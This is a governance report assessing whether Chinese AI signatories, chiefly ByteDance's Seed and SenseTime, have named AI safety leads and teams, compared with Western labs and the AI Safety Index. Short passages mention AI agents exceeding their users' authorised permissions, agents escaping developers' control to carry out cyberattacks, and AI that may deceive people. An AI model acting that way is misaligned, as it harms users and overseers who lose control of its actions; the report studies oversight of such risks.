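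The department is also responsible for the risks that an AI agent exceeds the limits its user has authorised and that an advanced model contributes to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. An ordinary security or content team would be unlikely to cover either risk. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) adds that the department is to prepare for unforeseen threats.

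Seed confirmed the team's existence a day later in a recruitment post on its official WeChat account. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed wants to hire ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Their work will include automated searches for vulnerabilities, tools that monitor and explain a model's behaviour, and test environments for agents. Seed also said it would seek independent testing.

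The ten recruits will join members of Seed's Responsible AI team and some of the Chat team, who are moving to the department. The Chat team is probably the group for consumer-facing dialogue models that Seed created in an earlier reorganisation, which TechNode also covered. If so, some of the new safety staff know from experience how Seed trains its chatbots. The department's total size is unknown.

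Seed promised the team computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. Commitment I does not require this, but a safety team without enough computing power can run only limited tests on a large model. The promise is hard to check because "comparable" could refer to the team's total computing power or to each researcher's share, and a small team would get far less under the second reading.

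The table shows how the two departments differ.

| | August 2026 department | October 2026 department |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI数据与安全 (AI data and safety, or security) | Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness |
| Head | Wang Yinglei | Yan Lin |
| Place in the company | Top level, alongside Seed | Inside Seed |
| Origin | Several data teams, one of them set up in 2023 | The Responsible AI team and part of the Chat team |
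| Main work | Supplying and checking training data | Evaluating, aligning and monitoring models |
| Safety team under Commitment I? | No, on present evidence | Yes |

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists "Bytedance's new safety department" among the topics of its 15 October issue. The issue came out two days after the news about Seed, so the phrase almost certainly refers to Yan's department. It isn't evidence that Wang's department is a safety team.

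### Yan Lin as safety lead

ByteDance gets the highest grade, "named safety lead". 吕 (2026) writes in *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* that ByteDance Seed's large-model safety and alignment department is 由严林负责, "with Yan Lin in charge". This wording is close to that of Commitment I, whose term for a safety lead, 安全负责人, also contains 负责, "to be in charge".

The team's existence is better documented than Yan's appointment. Seed itself announced the team, but the appointment became public through the internal email. Several outlets named Yan in nearly identical wording, so their reports probably all come from that email and count as one source. It is still a good source, because The Paper reported a specific post and reporting line, and Seed's announcement the next day confirmed that the team existed.

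Yan is probably two levels below ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025) reported in February that Wu Yonghui would report directly to Liang. Wu then ran Seed's basic research, and Zhu Wenjia led Seed as a whole. Wu has since become head of Seed, so he very likely still reports directly to Liang. Wu's new role also means that Yan reports to the person in charge of building the models.

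Most of the other duties in Commitment I also have some counterpart in the department's plans. Seed wants to apply safety research during training, evaluation and deployment, which covers most of a model's life cycle. Its behaviour specifications could contain risk baselines, but no report mentions a level of risk at which Seed would hold back a model. The reports also don't mention safeguards for open-source releases.

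The Paper called Seed the first frontier AI laboratory in China to set up a separate safety and alignment department. Zhipu had reported its Safety Center three months earlier but described the center's work as immediate product safety, so the claim may be right. Even if it is, other laboratories may have safety teams within larger departments.

AsiaOne described the announcement as a rare public disclosure for a major Chinese developer, so if another group hasn't announced a safety team, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

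### Does Seed's department cover Volcano Engine?

Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud arm, made the promise, and Seed is a different part of the group. Seed's department can still do much of what Volcano Engine promised, because Volcano Engine sells access to Seed's models. If Seed tests a model for misuse and trains it to refuse dangerous requests, Volcano Engine's customers get the safer model.

Commitment I also covers deployment, where Seed is less directly involved. A business customer can connect a model to its own files, give it new instructions or let it act as an agent with permissions that Seed never tested. Somebody has to decide what customers may do with the models and respond when an application causes harm. Seed's protective systems and risk monitoring might extend to ByteDance's cloud service, Volcano Engine, but the reports about the department do not mention the service.

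On a strict reading, only a team inside Volcano Engine, the cloud arm, would count. That seems too strict, because a second team there would know less about how Seed trained the models.

ByteDance has therefore very probably kept the promise for the models it develops. It is unknown who assesses the risks of what Volcano Engine's customers build with them. A Volcano Engine document would largely settle this if it named a person or unit with that job, or explained how Seed's department assesses those risks.

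The August department ranks higher but is a weaker candidate. It provides data for all of ByteDance's foundation models, including those Volcano Engine sells, but supplying data does not involve assessing the risks of the resulting models.

### Did the pledge lead to the new department?

ByteDance set up Seed's department about 22 months after Volcano Engine signed the Commitments. No law required it to, so the pledge might have been a cause. But 22 months is a long delay, especially as CAICT wanted progress reports within three months, and no news report connects the department with the Commitments.

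Seed gave a commercial reason in its recruitment post, calling safety and alignment core capabilities that will determine whether companies can deploy models at scale. This is plausible, because a business will hesitate to give an agent access to its systems if the agent may exceed its permissions. 杨 also mentions frequent incidents, including cyberattacks by agents that had escaped their developers' control. China and the United States were discussing AI guardrails at the time, and TC260 had released the third version of its safety framework a month earlier.

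With so many other reasons, the pledge was probably a minor influence at most. The founding date of ByteDance's Responsible AI team could change this assessment, but all that is known is that the team existed before October 2026. If ByteDance formed it in early 2025, shortly before CAICT's deadline, the pledge would be a much more likely cause. If the team dates from 2023, ByteDance may already have had what it was promising when it signed.

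### Alibaba's two layers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Alibaba Cloud with a "two-layered safety strategy" that involves the Alibaba security team and a model-level team for Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models.

Alibaba presumably divides safety work roughly between the people who train its models and a security team. This makes sense because the people who train a model can change what it has learned, for example by teaching it to refuse certain requests, while a security team can screen inputs and outputs, look for abuse and handle incidents across many products.

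The second layer, the security team, clearly illustrates the difficulty with old departments. A company of Alibaba's size would need such a team even if it had never built a model, so the team's existence is weak evidence of work on AI safety. Its place in the model-safety strategy does suggest that Alibaba has extended the team's work to AI, though when it did so is not known.

Alibaba's disclosures are also indirect evidence that somebody at the company assesses model risk. The institute found that Alibaba discloses more than its peers about how prone its models are to misalignment, meaning acting against their developers' intentions. A company has to measure this before disclosing it. The measurements could come from the Qwen team, the security team or both.

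Having two layers can leave it unclear who is responsible for some decisions. If the security team finds a problem that only retraining can fix, somebody has to decide whether the Qwen team will delay a release to retrain the model. The institute urged Alibaba to publish a full safety framework and its governance structure, which would be natural places to explain who makes that decision.

Alibaba's grade is "described but unnamed structure". "Qwen model-level team" describes where a team works and is probably not its official name. The grade would rise if a company document named either unit and described its work on AI risk, and would rise further if the document named the person in charge.

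The index assesses Alibaba Cloud, but Alibaba (China) signed the commitments. This mismatch matters less than the similar one at ByteDance, as long as the security team serves the whole group.

The 2023 measures very probably required Alibaba to have an ethics committee, but having one would not by itself raise the grade. It would be better evidence if Alibaba explained that the committee reviews Qwen models before release and relies on one of the two layers for its tests.

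### Tencent

The evidence on Tencent is CAICT's brief mention of an organisation for AI safety governance, with no founding date. CAICT probably got this from Tencent, which helped with the report. The organisation could be anything from a full-time team to a committee of department heads.

This is enough for the grade "general statement", which should be read as a minimum. Tencent is listed in Hong Kong, and its successive sustainability reports would be a good place to look for the organisation's name and the year it first appeared.

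Tencent signed through Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems. The organisation that CAICT mentions covers this signatory if it serves the whole group. If it belongs to a single business, such as games or cloud services, an outsider would need to check whether its work includes Tencent's own AI models.

### Baidu, Ant and Huawei

The older departments at these three companies differ, and so do the likely mistakes.

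**Baidu** operates driverless taxis as well as a chatbot. Commitment I is not limited to language models, so on a lenient reading, a team that assesses the risks of the taxis' AI driving software could satisfy it. But that team would not cover the chatbot, and a promise to manage AI risk across development and deployment should apply to both products. The best evidence would be a unit that covers all of Baidu's AI, or a separate one for its language models.

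**Ant** runs a payment business, where "risk management" usually means stopping fraud and bad loans. A large risk department at Ant is evidence of a safety team only if its work includes the behaviour of AI models.

Concordia AI reports that Ant and Tsinghua University published a five-layer security framework in 2026 for the life cycle of OpenClaw, an AI agent. It credits OpenClaw with making agent safety a prominent national concern. The framework is relevant to Commitment VI, which covers researching frontier risks and sharing the findings. Like DeepSeek's safety tests, it is evidence of expertise, in this case in agent security, but it doesn't show who is responsible for the safety of the company's own products.

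**Huawei** sells network equipment, and foreign governments have questioned its security for years. For this reason alone, Huawei needs a large cybersecurity organisation. A security officer who answers customers' questions about hidden access to a network does different work from someone who tests Huawei's AI models for dangerous capabilities. One person could be responsible for both, but that claim would need a source.

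Baidu is also listed in Hong Kong, so its reports are the natural place to look for a mention of such a unit. Ant and Huawei are not listed, so their not mentioning one would be weaker evidence that none exists. But both signed through their main companies, so a group-wide team at either would clearly cover the signatory.

### The six groups compared

| Group | Grade | Main evidence and date | Safety lead | In place before December 2024? |
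|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Named safety lead | Seed's safety department: internal email, in TechNode (13 October 2026); recruitment post, in AsiaOne (15 October 2026) | Yan Lin, who reports to Wu Yonghui, head of Seed | Department: no. Responsible AI team, which moved into it: unknown |
| Alibaba | Described but unnamed structure | Qwen model-level team and Alibaba security team, in the index from the Future of Life Institute (July 2026) | Unknown | Unknown |
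| Tencent | General statement, as a minimum | Organisation for AI safety governance, mentioned by CAICT (January 2026) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Baidu | Not graded | None on a team or lead | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ant | Not graded | None on a team or lead; agent security framework with Tsinghua University, noted by Concordia AI (2026) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Huawei | Not graded | None on a team or lead | Unknown | Unknown |

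## The other signatories: established AI firms, 360 and the state telecom operators

SenseTime has publicly named the chair of a committee that reviews its AI products for risk. This earns it the highest grade, though its case is less clear than ByteDance's. iFlytek, Megvii, 4Paradigm, 360, China Telecom's AI company and China Mobile are ungraded because their entries are not based on a search of their reports or the Chinese press.

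### SenseTime's ethics committee

The computer vision firm SenseTime has had an AI Ethics and Governance Committee since 2020, according to its *Sustainability Report 2024*. The committee issued a white paper on AI governance under its own name in September 2022, so it existed more than two years before the pledge.

Zhang Wang, a vice-president of SenseTime, chairs the committee and signed the opening letter of *商汤科技AI伦理与治理* (2025), the company's brochure on its approach to AI ethics. Company executives and outside experts sit on the committee, set its direction and approve policies. A secretariat runs its daily business, and working groups carry out projects.

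According to an organisation chart in SenseTime's sustainability report for 2025, one of the groups handles AI ethics reviews, another handles information security, and others deal with technical standards, industry research and public relations. Apart from Zhang, the brochure identifies only Mei Ying, the contact at the secretariat, as working for the committee. SenseTime does not list the other members.

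The committee counts as a team under the grading rules because its secretariat and ethics review group work between meetings. The number of people involved is unknown, and some may spend little time on risk. Much of the brochure covers forums, awards and visits by officials.

The committee serves the whole group, so it very probably covers the legal entity that signed, Shanghai SenseTime Intelligent Technology. It is less certain that it covers SenseTime's newer ventures. SenseTime is reorganising businesses such as smart cars, healthcare, retail and home robots into companies with their own chief executives, and it does not explain whether their products will still go through the group's review.

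### How SenseTime reviews a product

SenseTime sorts its products into five risk grades, which determine how closely the ethics team examines them.

| Risk grade | Type of product | Review |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Contains no machine learning | None |
| E1 | No obvious effect on product safety, personal rights, fair markets, public safety or the environment | Mainly a self-check |
| E2 | An indirect or potentially important effect on any of these | Special assessment |
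| E3 | A direct effect on any of these | Strict review at every stage |
| E4 | Violates the law or SenseTime's ethical principles | Banned |

The business team opens a request on an internal platform and completes a self-check. The ethics team then assigns a grade. If the grade is E4, the business team has to redesign the product or drop it.

Before release, the ethics team reviews the product again. If it finds problems, the business team must fix them and resubmit the product. SenseTime says that only products that pass may launch. After launch, the ethics team follows up on all E3 products and some E2 products, for example by checking documents and surveying users.

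This process matches several duties in Commitment I. It covers a product from planning to use, and it sets out what happens when a reviewer finds a risk. The ban on E4 products is also a very general risk baseline. SenseTime has not published a measurable limit on model capabilities.

The risks SenseTime discusses in the brochure are mostly privacy, poor or poisoned data, opaque decisions, discrimination and misleading content. The brochure does not mention the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The reviewers could consider such risks under "public safety", but outsiders have no evidence that they do.

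SenseTime's ethics review also may not cover its open-source models. The company describes the review as a process for products, and does not make clear whether a research model that anyone can download counts as a product. It released two families of such models in 2025, SenseNova-SI and NEO.

### Is Zhang Wang a safety lead?

SenseTime calls Zhang the chair of an ethics committee, not a safety lead. The two roles could arguably be treated as equivalent, because the committee's work includes AI risk assessment and the reviews cover product safety and public safety. In the opening letter, Zhang also says that one of the committee's aims is to build safety into the whole life cycle of the business.

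The argument against this is that a second SenseTime body could also fill the role. The company's Information Security Management Committee, which consists of a chair and the heads of the main departments, has a working group on the security of generative AI products. SenseTime reports in its chapter on information security, not the one on ethics, that it upgraded a system for testing these products in 2025. The system checks for harmful content and resistance to attack, and SenseTime assesses products before they go online.

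The security committee may therefore be responsible for much of the model testing. SenseTime does not name the committee's chair or say who decides if the two committees disagree about a product.

On balance, SenseTime's grade is "named safety lead", because Commitment I calls for someone in charge of assessing AI risk, and Zhang heads the body that SenseTime presents as the centre of that work. But a reader who thinks a safety lead must also be responsible for testing models could reasonably give the lower grade, "named team without a named lead".

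The committee had a chair before the pledge. A photograph in the brochure shows the chair at an event in December 2022, but the caption does not give a name. The earliest event at which the brochure identifies Zhang as chair is the signing of an agreement with Indonesia's government in July 2025. Zhang may have held the post for years by then, so the date for the lead is "unknown".

### Outside checks on the committee

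Most of this evidence comes from SenseTime itself, but outsiders have examined the committee at least twice. In 2024, a third party audited SenseTime's ethics rules, its review platform, individual reviews and the standards that reviewers apply. SenseTime said it would improve the process in response, but it did not name the auditor or the problems the auditor found.

In January 2025, SenseTime passed a pilot certification for ethics committees, which the science ministry and the market regulator had launched together. This is good evidence that its committee functions in practice. But the certification covers how a company manages ethics reviews, so it does not show that anyone at SenseTime tests models for dangerous capabilities.

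Praise from AIIA is weaker evidence, because SenseTime helps run the group that praised it. The company has been a deputy head of the alliance's working group on technology ethics since January 2024, and the same group later named it an outstanding member.

At least one member of SenseTime's board has taken a public position on severe AI risks. SenseTime's annual report for 2025 lists Xue Lan, an independent director, as chair of the board's Corporate Governance Committee, which oversees environmental, social and governance matters. SenseTime's strategy for these matters includes AI ethics. Xue is also a dean at Tsinghua University and, according to Concordia AI, signed the July 2025 statement warning that advanced AI systems may deceive people and escape human control. SenseTime does not report whether or how often Xue's committee discusses the ethics reviews.

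### Comparing two years of reports

SenseTime's sustainability reports for 2024 and 2025 come before and after the pledge, so differences between them may show its effects. But a company can also describe an old arrangement for the first time. The table therefore compares the two reports and checks the differences against the dates in the brochure.

| Subject | Report for 2024 | Report for 2025 | Did SenseTime change something after signing? |
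|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Dates from 2020; SenseTime revised its charter in 2024 | A chart shows the secretariat and working groups | No evidence of it; the description is fuller |
| Risk grades | Reviewers grade a product's risks | Reviewers use grades E0 to E4 | No; the scale dates from 2022 |
| Review before release | Reviewers confirm that a product's safeguards meet the requirements | Only products that pass may launch | Probably not; a system from 2021 already let SenseTime reject or stop products |
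| Working group on generative AI product security | On the organisation chart | On the organisation chart | No |
| Outside checks | Third-party audit | Certification pilot | Yes, but of an existing committee |
| AI ethics standards that SenseTime helped to write | 34 | More than 80 | Possibly, but this is not evidence about a team or lead |

In the brochure, SenseTime dates its five-level risk scale to 2022, along with a review group and a network of "ethics risk contacts" who link the business teams to the committee. A reader with only the two sustainability reports could wrongly conclude that SenseTime created the scale to fulfil Commitment I, because the detailed scale first appears there in the first full year after the pledge.

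SenseTime's working group on generative AI is already on the chart in the 2024 report, so the company probably set it up before signing the pledge or very soon afterwards. The 2023 report might settle which. Read alone, the 2025 report could make the group look like a response to the pledge.

SenseTime revised the charter and its ethics governance rules at some point in 2024 but does not describe the changes. The companies signed the pledge on 24 December, so the revision almost certainly came before it. The 2023 ethics review measures are a more likely reason for the revision than the pledge.

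The certification is the clearest new event, but the pledge is unlikely to have caused it. SenseTime passed in January 2025, only weeks after signing, which was hardly enough time to build a committee and have it certified. The pledge is more likely to have led to the upgraded tests for generative AI products, which SenseTime dates to 2025 and which are the kind of work Commitment I describes. However, an upgrade implies that an earlier version existed, and SenseTime does not link the work to the pledge.

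SenseTime's internal rules on the safety management of large models could still change this assessment. SenseTime lists the rules, which set red lines for data compliance and content, but gives no date for them. If they date from 2023, they were probably a response to that year's regulations on generative AI, whereas a 2025 date would be some evidence that SenseTime extended its system after signing.

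Based on the available evidence, SenseTime had a committee, a committee chair and a review process well before December 2024, and the committee's remit has not visibly changed since then. SenseTime has very probably kept its promise, mostly by continuing what it was already doing.

### iFlytek, Megvii and 4Paradigm

iFlytek, known for speech recognition, is listed in Shenzhen. iFlytek's sustainability report for 2025 has a section on the company's governance of environmental and social matters and another on information security and privacy. Both are places where iFlytek might describe an AI ethics committee, but their contents are not checked here. The most useful find would be a unit that assesses what iFlytek's models do, for example when they give a pupil or a patient wrong advice.

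Megvii applied to list in Hong Kong in 2019 and in Shanghai in 2021. Such applications describe a company's committees and risks in detail, but both of Megvii's came before the pledge. They could show that Megvii already had an ethics committee and who chaired it, but not whether the committee still exists or took on new duties after December 2024. That would need a later source, such as a company announcement or an interview.

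4Paradigm has been listed in Hong Kong since 2023, so its annual and sustainability reports cover the years before and after the pledge. It sells software that other businesses use to build and run AI. It matters whether its reviewers examine only the software or also what customers do with it. A bank might use the software to decide who gets a loan, and a fault in the resulting model could harm applicants who have no direct dealings with 4Paradigm.

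### 360 sells security

360 is a cybersecurity company, so evidence about its "AI security" is likely to be plentiful but misleading. It sells products that protect other organisations' computers, networks and, increasingly, AI systems. It also develops its own large model, 360 Zhinao. Commitment I concerns how 360 manages the risks of its own AI, which its products for customers don't show.

Suppose 360 sells a filter that stops a bank's chatbot from revealing account details. The engineers who build it know a good deal about how chatbots fail. But they may never have tested 360's own model, and their manager may be responsible only for selling filters. The same applies to researchers who find flaws in other companies' AI software. Their work shows that 360 has people who could staff a safety team.

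The evidence would be much stronger if 360 stated that the same engineers test its own models before release, or that its own products must pass the tests it sells. Job titles also need careful reading. A "head of AI security" might run a product line, in which case their main task is to increase sales. A head of model risk who reviews 360's releases would fit Commitment I, even if the two worked in the same department.

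360 is listed in Shanghai, so its annual and sustainability reports are the first place to look for a safety team or lead for its own models. They were not checked for this report, and it is unknown whether 360 has either.

### Who is responsible in a state-owned enterprise?

State-owned enterprises make their leaders responsible for security. Under Communist Party rules from 2017, an organisation's Party committee has the main responsibility for cybersecurity. Its top leader is the "first responsible person" (第一责任人), and the member of the leadership who oversees cybersecurity is the "directly responsible person" (直接责任人). The guiding principle is that whoever is in charge of an activity is responsible for its security (谁主管谁负责).

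Large state enterprises commonly follow this model, so China Mobile and China Telecom very probably had senior people responsible for cybersecurity long before the pledge, in addition to the officers that the laws on networks and data require. But the 2017 rules are about cybersecurity, and these duties cover the behaviour of AI models only if a company extends them. It is unknown whether either operator has done so.

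The system also makes it easy to give a formal answer to Commitment I. A state enterprise could name its chairman as the first responsible person for all security, including AI, but the chairman is responsible for almost everything else too and is unlikely to supervise the assessment of a model. Naming the directly responsible leader, or the head of the department that tests models, would be much more informative.

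Readers could mistake two other posts for AI safety roles. A "safety director" (安全总监) at a telecom operator may work on preventing falls and electric shocks among staff who put up masts and lay cables, because 安全 also covers workplace safety. Since 2022, the government body that supervises central state enterprises has required them to have a chief compliance officer, a role the general counsel takes on. This officer might check whether an AI service is legal without considering whether it is safe.

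The best evidence would be a published list of the leaders' duties that includes AI safety, or an internal rule that makes a particular department responsible for assessing models. Comparing such lists from 2024 and 2026 could show whether AI was added later.

The listed company China Mobile Limited is only part of the group that signed, so its reports may describe a team that does not serve the whole group, though this would still be useful evidence. China Telecom's listed company may publish reports that are too general to show who assesses the models its AI subsidiary builds, so the subsidiary's own website and job advertisements could be more useful.

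### The five companies that joined in 2025

Documents from Honor, vivo, ZTE, Qi An Xin and Sangfor were not checked for this report either, so it is unknown whether any of them has disclosed a safety lead or team.

### The seven firms compared

| Firm | Grade | Main evidence and date | Safety lead | In place before December 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | Named safety lead, with some doubt about the scope of the post | AI Ethics and Governance Committee, in its ethics brochure (December 2025) and its sustainability reports for 2024 and 2025 | Zhang Wang, vice-president and chair of the committee | Committee and post of chair: yes. Zhang as chair: unknown |
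| iFlytek | Not graded | Not checked | Unknown | Unknown |
| Megvii | Not graded | Not checked | Unknown | Unknown |
| 4Paradigm | Not graded | Not checked | Unknown | Unknown |
| 360 | Not graded | Not checked | Unknown | Unknown |
| China Telecom's AI company | Not graded | Not checked | Unknown | Unknown |
| China Mobile | Not graded | Not checked | Unknown | Unknown |

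## How much authority the disclosed posts have

ByteDance and SenseTime have each named someone in charge of AI risk, but neither has made clear whether that person can stop a release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish more about how they make such decisions, though their documents mostly leave the final decision to senior executives. Commitment I does not require a safety lead to have any particular powers, so a company can fulfil it by appointing someone with little authority.

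### Six tests of authority

| Test | Evidence that would pass it |
|---|---|
| Named holder | A person's name and a statement of what they are responsible for |
| Reporting line | A superior outside the business that builds or sells the AI, or direct access to the board |
| Staff and budget | The number of staff and the money and computing power they can use |
| Access to test results | A rule that the safety lead sees full results before a release |
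| Say over releases | A written rule that a model needs the lead's approval, and an account of who can overrule the lead |
| Protection for staff | A published policy against retaliation that covers concerns about AI safety |

Most of these tests have a counterpart in the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories agree to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the company. They also agree to give those people enough staff, money, computing power and information, and to release a model only if its risks are acceptable.

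Testers might find a week before launch that a model gives useful help with cyberattacks. A safety lead who never sees the result can't act on it. A lead who can only give advice may lose the argument to a product manager with a deadline. A lead whose approval is required can delay the launch, unless someone more senior can overrule that decision. If the lead sides with the product manager, it matters whether the testers can take their concerns elsewhere without risking their jobs.

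The most important test is therefore whether the people in these posts have a say over releases. A record of a decision, such as a launch that the safety lead delayed, would be even better evidence than a written rule, but the evidence on the seventeen signatories includes no such case.

### What the signatories disclose

Only three signatories have disclosed a post or a named team to which a reader can apply these tests.

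| Test | Yan Lin, ByteDance | Zhang Wang, SenseTime | Safety Center, Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named holder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reporting line | To the head of Seed, which builds the models | Unknown | Unknown |
| Staff and budget | Hiring ten researchers; total staff and budget unknown | A secretariat and working groups; size and budget unknown | At least ten technical staff; budget unknown |
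| Access to test results | Very likely, since the department develops safety evaluations | Product reviews; unknown for the security committee's model tests | Likely, since the centre works on preventing jailbreaks |
| Say over releases | Unknown | Only products that pass ethics review may launch | Unknown; a separate ethics committee reviews models before launch |
| Protection for staff | Unknown | Unknown | No public policy found |

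SenseTime has the firmest rule on releases, but it does not say who can overrule the ethics team or whether Zhang takes part in individual decisions.

At ByteDance, Yan reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui, who can change how Seed trains a model. But Wu also has to deliver new models, and outsiders do not know whether Yan can take a disagreement with Wu to the chief executive.

Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it has a written policy of promptly informing a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which the survey form defines as a level of risk that bars deployment. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify anyone.

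Taken literally, Zhipu's answer means the company has such a threshold and someone decides when a model has crossed it. But Zhipu has not published the threshold, and it may have just picked the closest option on the form.

Alibaba has not published who heads its two layers of safety work or whom they report to, so most of the tests cannot be applied to them. It does tell employees, in its code of ethics, to report breaches of the law or company policy to a compliance officer, and it promises not to retaliate. The institute found nothing in the code specific to AI safety, and notes that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, which makes a company's own policy more important.

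### Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

These four companies have all published frameworks for managing severe AI risks, which the Future of Life Institute examined for its index.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models on the basis of risk assessments. The officer also oversees the resources for this work and receives reports that Anthropic has broken its own rules. Staff can submit these reports anonymously or take them to an executive who does not report to the officer. The chief executive has the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what Anthropic does next.

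Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects some of the board's members, learn of these decisions after the chief executive and the officer have made them. The institute could not tell whether either body can veto a decision. Both must approve a decision, however, if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose greater risks anyway. About once a year, Anthropic is to commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right.

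At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from several departments reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The group concluded that the "thinking" version of GPT-5 had reached OpenAI's "High" capability threshold and needed adequate safeguards before release. Outsiders have no documented example like this for any signatory's safety team. But OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's recommendations, a power the institute wants them to give up. A board committee can reverse the leaders' decisions.

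Google DeepMind is much vaguer. It requires "the appropriate governance function" to approve a model before external release, but does not say who that is. The institute found no executive risk officer, no audit of how the company follows its framework, and no named board committee on risk. It recommended that Google DeepMind appoint such an officer, set up an independent audit and make clear who decides. Outsiders cannot tell which internal body could halt a release over executives' objections.

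Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for carrying out risk assessments under the supervision of the Chief AI Officer. The Chief AI Officer approves releases and must ensure that the director has enough staff, money and computing power. Meta's framework describes no audit and does not specify what power the board has over a release.

The four companies are ahead of the signatories mainly in explaining how a decision moves from testers to executives. Google DeepMind is the exception, since SenseTime is clearer about who reviews a product. But Google DeepMind's framework covers severe risks from advanced models, while SenseTime mostly discusses more ordinary risks.

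These companies can also rewrite their own rules. The institute found that all four had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. An officer who enforces such a policy has less power after the company loosens it, even if the job description stays the same.

### Does Moonshot disclose more?

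Moonshot, which did not sign the Commitments, has disclosed less than ByteDance about who is responsible for safety, but more than the signatories about how safety affected a particular release.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than its predecessor.

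Moonshot, which never signed the commitments, also said it aims not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a risk baseline for a dangerous capability, and the evidence on the signatories contains nothing similar. Moonshot has therefore disclosed more about risk baselines and open-source safeguards than the signatories have.

The baseline can change, however. If a competitor releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can release a stronger one too without extending the frontier.

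Somebody at Moonshot had the authority to make the model worse at a task for the sake of safety. AsiaOne does not report who. It could have been a safety team, the head of research or the chief executive, but it is unknown whether Moonshot has a safety team or a safety lead. A week before the announcement, China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. That was probably too late to affect the training data, but Moonshot may already have expected tighter rules.

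### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Three of the nine are among the seventeen signatories: Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which the index assesses through Alibaba Cloud. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey.

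Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China. They gave each company a letter grade for each domain they reviewed and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain scores.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
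|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The governance grade has four indicators. One is whether a company's legal structure requires it to put safety ahead of profit. The other three concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy the company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. None of the four covers safety leads or release decisions.

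Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are ordinary for-profit companies without a public whistleblowing policy, so they were unlikely to get a good grade. The institute rated the quality of each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Alibaba averaged 0.5, and Zhipu and DeepSeek scored zero.

Alibaba's code of ethics probably explains why its governance grade is slightly better than the other two. Reviewers also considered Alibaba's 2021 dismissal of an employee who had publicly accused a manager and a client of sexual assault. The dismissal shows how Alibaba treated a complainant at the time, but it is weak evidence of how much authority its AI safety staff have today.

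The "risk governance" indicator, in the safety frameworks domain, covers safety leads and release decisions. Reviewers raised Zhipu's and Alibaba's grades in this domain slightly for having dedicated safety teams. But for all three Chinese companies, the evidence sheet on who makes decisions contains only the text of Commitment I, marked as for reference. The sheet lists internal challenge, audit and board oversight as "not applicable". Reviewers therefore had the companies' promises but almost no evidence of what powers anyone had received.

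The institute also gave the three companies identical recommendations, which suggests that the reviewers had little evidence to tell them apart.

### How fair are the grades?

The index cannot show how the signatories perform as a group because it covers only three of the seventeen. The institute chose companies mainly for the capability of their models, so these three may not be typical of the rest. The index's evidence also ends four months before ByteDance announced its safety department.

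Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, which left reviewers with less evidence about them. Zhipu answered but still did worse than Alibaba on governance, partly because it reported only that its whistleblowing arrangements had not changed. The institute lists no source for Zhipu's scores on policy quality. It used answers from the previous edition for xAI, which also did not respond this time. If Zhipu described a policy in its earlier answers, its score of zero is too low.

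Companies also get credit in the grades for publishing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. The scores do not show how much power a safety team has, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that they do not certify how safely models perform in use.

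This matters most for an F, the lowest grade on the governance scale, which means that accountability is "absent or nominal". For DeepSeek, the evidence supports only "unknown".

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave every company at least a D for governance. Zhipu and DeepSeek fell to an F within about seven months, although the evidence in the latest edition describes no new failure at either. The fall may reflect stricter marking more than worse governance, because the panel gained a member between the editions and reviewers set their own weights.

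A more serious objection is that Chinese companies answer to regulators in ways that public documents do not show. The institute recognises this and gave reviewers summaries of Chinese law. It says Chinese companies make few voluntary promises, perhaps partly because they face different regulatory expectations.

However, its summary for risk governance states that no binding national rules apply, so reviewers who relied on it would not have known that ethics committees have the legal power to reject or suspend projects. Outsiders still cannot tell how often the committees use this power, or whether they consider dangerous capabilities.

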